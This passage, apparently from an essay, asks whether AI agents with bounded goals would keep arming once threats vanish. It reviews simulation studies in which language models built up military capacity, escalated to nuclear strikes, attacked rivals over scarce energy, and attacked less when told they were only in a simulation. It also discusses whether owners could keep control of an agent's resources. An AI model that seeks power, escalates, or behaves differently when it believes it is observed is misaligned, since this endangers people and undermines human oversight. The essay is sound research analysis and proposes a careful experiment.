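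An agent with one small, unending goal would probably disarm less readily than states did. Taxpayers, soldiers and voters pushed states to cut, and such an agent might have none of them. But states also had armies, territory and recognized borders, so nobody could switch them off. An agent without these protections has more reason to feel insecure and much more reason to avoid provoking anyone.

### An admiral rather than a state

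An AI agent that works for a company is more like the British navy than like Britain. It uses computers, money and electricity that belong to somebody else. Its employer has other uses for them, and so has a reason to economize even if the agent does not.

Armed forces have usually wanted more than they got. Truman in the late 1940s and Congress in the late 1980s cut military budgets without waiting for officers to decide that the country had enough security.

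Owners might be able to take resources back by force, as well as refuse to supply them. In the same reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that an economically dominant firm would be much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing the world's resources. He made an exception for a sudden jump in abilities that surprised everyone.

This outside control works only while the owner can refuse to provide funding. Augustus could hardly have stopped paying his legions, because they were the basis of his power. A company that depended on an agent for its revenue, or that could no longer run its computers without it, might also be unable to cut the agent's budget.

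The owner also has to know what the agent needs. If a company asked the AI agent that managed its security how much security to buy, the agent would be in the same position as the arms industry in Eswaran's model. An agent that gave some weight to every possible danger could honestly report that more protection would help, so the company would need some other way to decide when to stop.

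## Do AI agents arm when nothing threatens them?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have built up armed forces in simulations where nobody had attacked them. But researchers nearly always gave the models rivals, so these experiments are better evidence of how models behave in a dangerous world than in a safe one.

### Eight nations before any attack

The best-known experiment, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), used five models that are now old. In each simulation, a single model ran all eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

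Each model played ten simulations in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 across all models. One scenario began with an invasion, another with a cyberattack, and the neutral one with no incident.

The nations could choose from 27 actions, including trade deals, nuclear strikes and disarmament. Each nation had a military capacity score that rose by one when it armed and fell by one when it disarmed. This score climbed steadily for every model in every scenario, including the neutral one. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models equated military spending with power and security.

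Arming did not always lead to violence. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 took no violent actions, while GPT-3.5 averaged about 11 per simulation, plus about one nuclear strike.

The neutral scenario still contained threats. In the text given to every model, a nation called Orange wanted its historic borders back by all available means, including force, and Red did not accept Pink's independence. Arming against such neighbours is as consistent with threat-tracking as with persistence.

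The models chose fairly similar mixes of actions for every nation, although the more peaceful nations rarely took the most violent ones. If arming had followed danger closely, Pink should have armed more than Green, which had no serious enemy. The similar mixes are weak evidence that Pink didn't, because the comparison groups arming with forming alliances and sharing intelligence.

Arming also cost almost nothing. Each increase in military capacity took 0.1 percent of national output, while a single trade agreement added 2 percent, enough to pay for about 20 increases. The models did not see these figures in advance, but the menu they chose from also favored arming. It described arming as strengthening the nation and mentioned no drawback, but warned that disarming might weaken deterrence. The steady rise is not very surprising when arming cost so little.

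Some of the rise may not have been deliberate arming anyway, because the score also went up when a nation signed a defence agreement.

### Newer models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest choice they made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices.

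The agents chose how to act in a crisis, not how large a force to keep, so this result doesn't show that AI agents never give up strength. The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and every scenario included an opponent. Most games ended when one side won a knockout victory, so the winner never had to decide what to do with its forces after beating its rival.

GPT-5.2 faced a milder threat in one game, against a copy of itself, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 40 turns. In other games without a deadline, against more aggressive opponents, it sometimes went as far as using tactical nuclear weapons. This fits the idea that AI agents escalate more when they face a greater threat, but the evidence comes from very few games.

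Deadlines had a much larger effect on GPT-5.2. On Payne's scale, 125 is nuclear signalling and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's highest level in each game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It won none of its games without a deadline and three-quarters of those with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

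*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It covers 320 games with four models, 80 in each of four versions. In the basic version, 65 percent of games ended in war. The figure was 81.3 percent with more players and 42.5 percent when the players could communicate. When the players knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war.

These results suggest that a deadline may not make an agent with a small goal safer, because the agent may become more aggressive as the deadline approaches. The comparison is limited, because in Payne's games the deadline meant victory for one side and defeat for the other. An agent that needs 32 paperclips by Friday faces no such contest unless somebody is trying to stop it.

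Benchmarks of foreign-policy decisions don't remove the threat either. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has models act for real states, nine in its escalation scenarios and 107 in its arms-control scenarios. A model that acts for Pakistan or France can draw on what it has read about that country's enemies and past policies, so its answer may reflect recall more than choice. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) measures diplomatic preferences. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) builds on the simulation by Rivera and colleagues but measures legal risk, moral harm and regional bias. Neither measures how large a force a safe state would keep.

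### Agents that only had to eat

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid, with no states or armies. The agents found energy, used it whether they moved or stood still, and died when it ran out. In most experiments, the prompt described these rules but gave the agents no goal. The study used eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

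In one experiment the agents could not attack each other, which makes it the closest case here to a world without enemies. It lasted 200 steps, food was plentiful, and every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. An agent needed 150 units of energy to reproduce. Most did so soon after reaching that level, but a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first.

Those reserves could be a precaution, since an agent could still starve. They could also be accidental, because an agent that keeps walking over food without reproducing will also build up a large reserve. Even a deliberate reserve would be a weak parallel to an army, because stored food threatens nobody.

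In another experiment, agents gathered around two rich patches of food. Once they had plenty of energy and could not reproduce further, those running on GPT-4.1-mini settled down, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring, although moving used twice as much energy as staying put. This difference between two models from the same developer is a reason to doubt that all AI agents respond to security in the same way.

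Violence depended heavily on scarcity. Masumori and Ikegami also put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials and the two Gemini models in 50 percent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials. These percentages look like six trials per model, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

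Some models also followed instructions that put their survival at risk. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead in every trial, and GPT-4o did so in a third of them.

### Which objections have researchers tested?

Language models may arm because they learn from human writing about international politics, which is mostly about conflict. Rivera and colleagues suggest this explanation but leave it for others to test. Payne answers a narrower version, that his Cold War setting led the models to act out the Cold War. He points out that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting and kept their own styles whichever side they played. That is a fair reply about the differences between the models, but it doesn't explain why none of them ever made a concession.

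The models may also arm because the prompts tell them to act as governments, and governments have armies. Rivera and colleagues tested part of this objection by rerunning the neutral scenario with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, ten simulations for each change to the prompt. One version removed the nations' goals, and another removed the history between them. The upward trend in military capacity mostly persisted. But no version removed both, so the prompts still gave the nations either ambitions or past disputes, and still told the models to act as governments.

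They also told the models that it was a simulation with no effect on human lives, and average escalation did not change significantly. In the grid experiment, adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83.3 percent to 16.7 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often. A model's behavior in a game may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior when it believes the stakes are real, and the size of this problem varies by model.

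The list of available actions may also lead models to arm, because a model that is repeatedly offered the option will sometimes choose it. Masumori and Ikegami tested whether the wording of the attack option mattered and found similar behaviour with milder words. Rivera and colleagues did not vary the price of arming or correct the lopsided descriptions, and these two factors seem more likely than the wording to have affected the result.

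Short games also give an agent little reason to disarm, because savings from a smaller army build up slowly. Rivera and colleagues simulated 14 days, which is too short for the savings to matter, and say that longer simulations cost too much. Payne's games lasted up to 40 turns, but his agents had nothing to spend the savings on.

### A common authority is not a beaten rival

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) looked at another way for a threat to end. The agents' goal was to survive, and each day they chose to farm, trade or fight over food and land. The simulation's structure is based on the work of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought people would accept a common ruler to escape constant violence.

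The choice between farming and fighting improves on the nation simulations, because an agent that fights for a day loses that day's harvest. But a ruler strong enough to protect everyone can also punish anyone who fights, and neither Britain in 1815 nor the United States in 1991 had such a ruler above it. If agents became peaceful under one, we could not tell whether safety alone would have led them to disarm, because they might be obeying the ruler.

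### An experiment that would test it

A brief search found no experiment in which a rival collapses midway and the survivor can cut its forces. The nation simulations may contain a few accidental cases. In at least one GPT-3.5 run, Blue severely damaged Orange with a nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues have released all their data, so anyone could check whether Orange's enemies armed less afterward. But a nuclear attack would also alarm the survivors, and the run lasted only two weeks.

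A proper test could start with two agents, each with 100 units to spend per turn. They could buy forces, the means to rebuild forces later, or hospitals, which would count towards their final score. After 20 turns, the researchers would copy the game. In one copy, one agent would lose its forces and most of its income, while in the other both agents would carry on as before.

The second copy matters because spending might have fallen anyway. Suppose the surviving agent spent 60 units a turn on forces before the split. Ten turns later, it spends 35 in the copy where its rival collapsed and 50 in the copy where the rival didn't. The collapse accounts for only 15 of the 25 units cut. Historians of the 1990s can't make this comparison because they can't observe what the United States would have spent if the Soviet Union had survived.

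The researchers would also vary how much warning the agent gets of a new rival and how long it needs to rebuild its force. The table uses the invented figures from the earlier insurance model, with turns in place of years, so keeping the force costs 1 a turn.

| Warning time | Rebuild time | Expected loss per turn from being late | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 3 turns | 0 | Cut |
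| 2 turns | 3 turns | 0.2 | Cut |
| 5 turns | 8 turns | 0.6 | Cut |
| 2 turns | 8 turns | 1.2 | Keep |

An agent that treated its forces as insurance would keep them only in the last case. Keeping them in all four would be strong evidence of persistence, while cutting them in all four would mean the agent was ignoring hypothetical rivals. A fifth version should tell the agent, truthfully, that no new rival can ever appear. That is the only version in which nothing threatens the agent, so any forces it kept there would be a waste.

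To test the argument about bounded goals, researchers could give some agents a goal that requires only a fixed number of hospitals and others a goal that rewards every extra one. If Bostrom is right, the first group should keep buying forces after building their hospitals, and the second group should buy fewer.

An agent might keep some of its forces out of inertia rather than by decision. To test this, forces could last until the agent sells them in half the games, and expire unless the agent renews them in the other half. An agent that had weighed the costs would keep about the same force in both.

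The game should have no fixed last turn, because agents seem to fight when they know which turn is last. A second version with the same rules but in business language would also be worth running. It would replace the state and its army with a warehouse that hires guards against thieves. If a model kept the army but dismissed the guards, the most likely explanation would be that it was influenced by what it had read about states.

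All this would take many more runs than most of these studies had (Rivera and colleagues had ten). Suppose half the agents would make deep cuts anyway, and a rival's collapse raised that to 70 percent. Researchers would need roughly 90 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat fewer if copies of the same game tend to develop alike.
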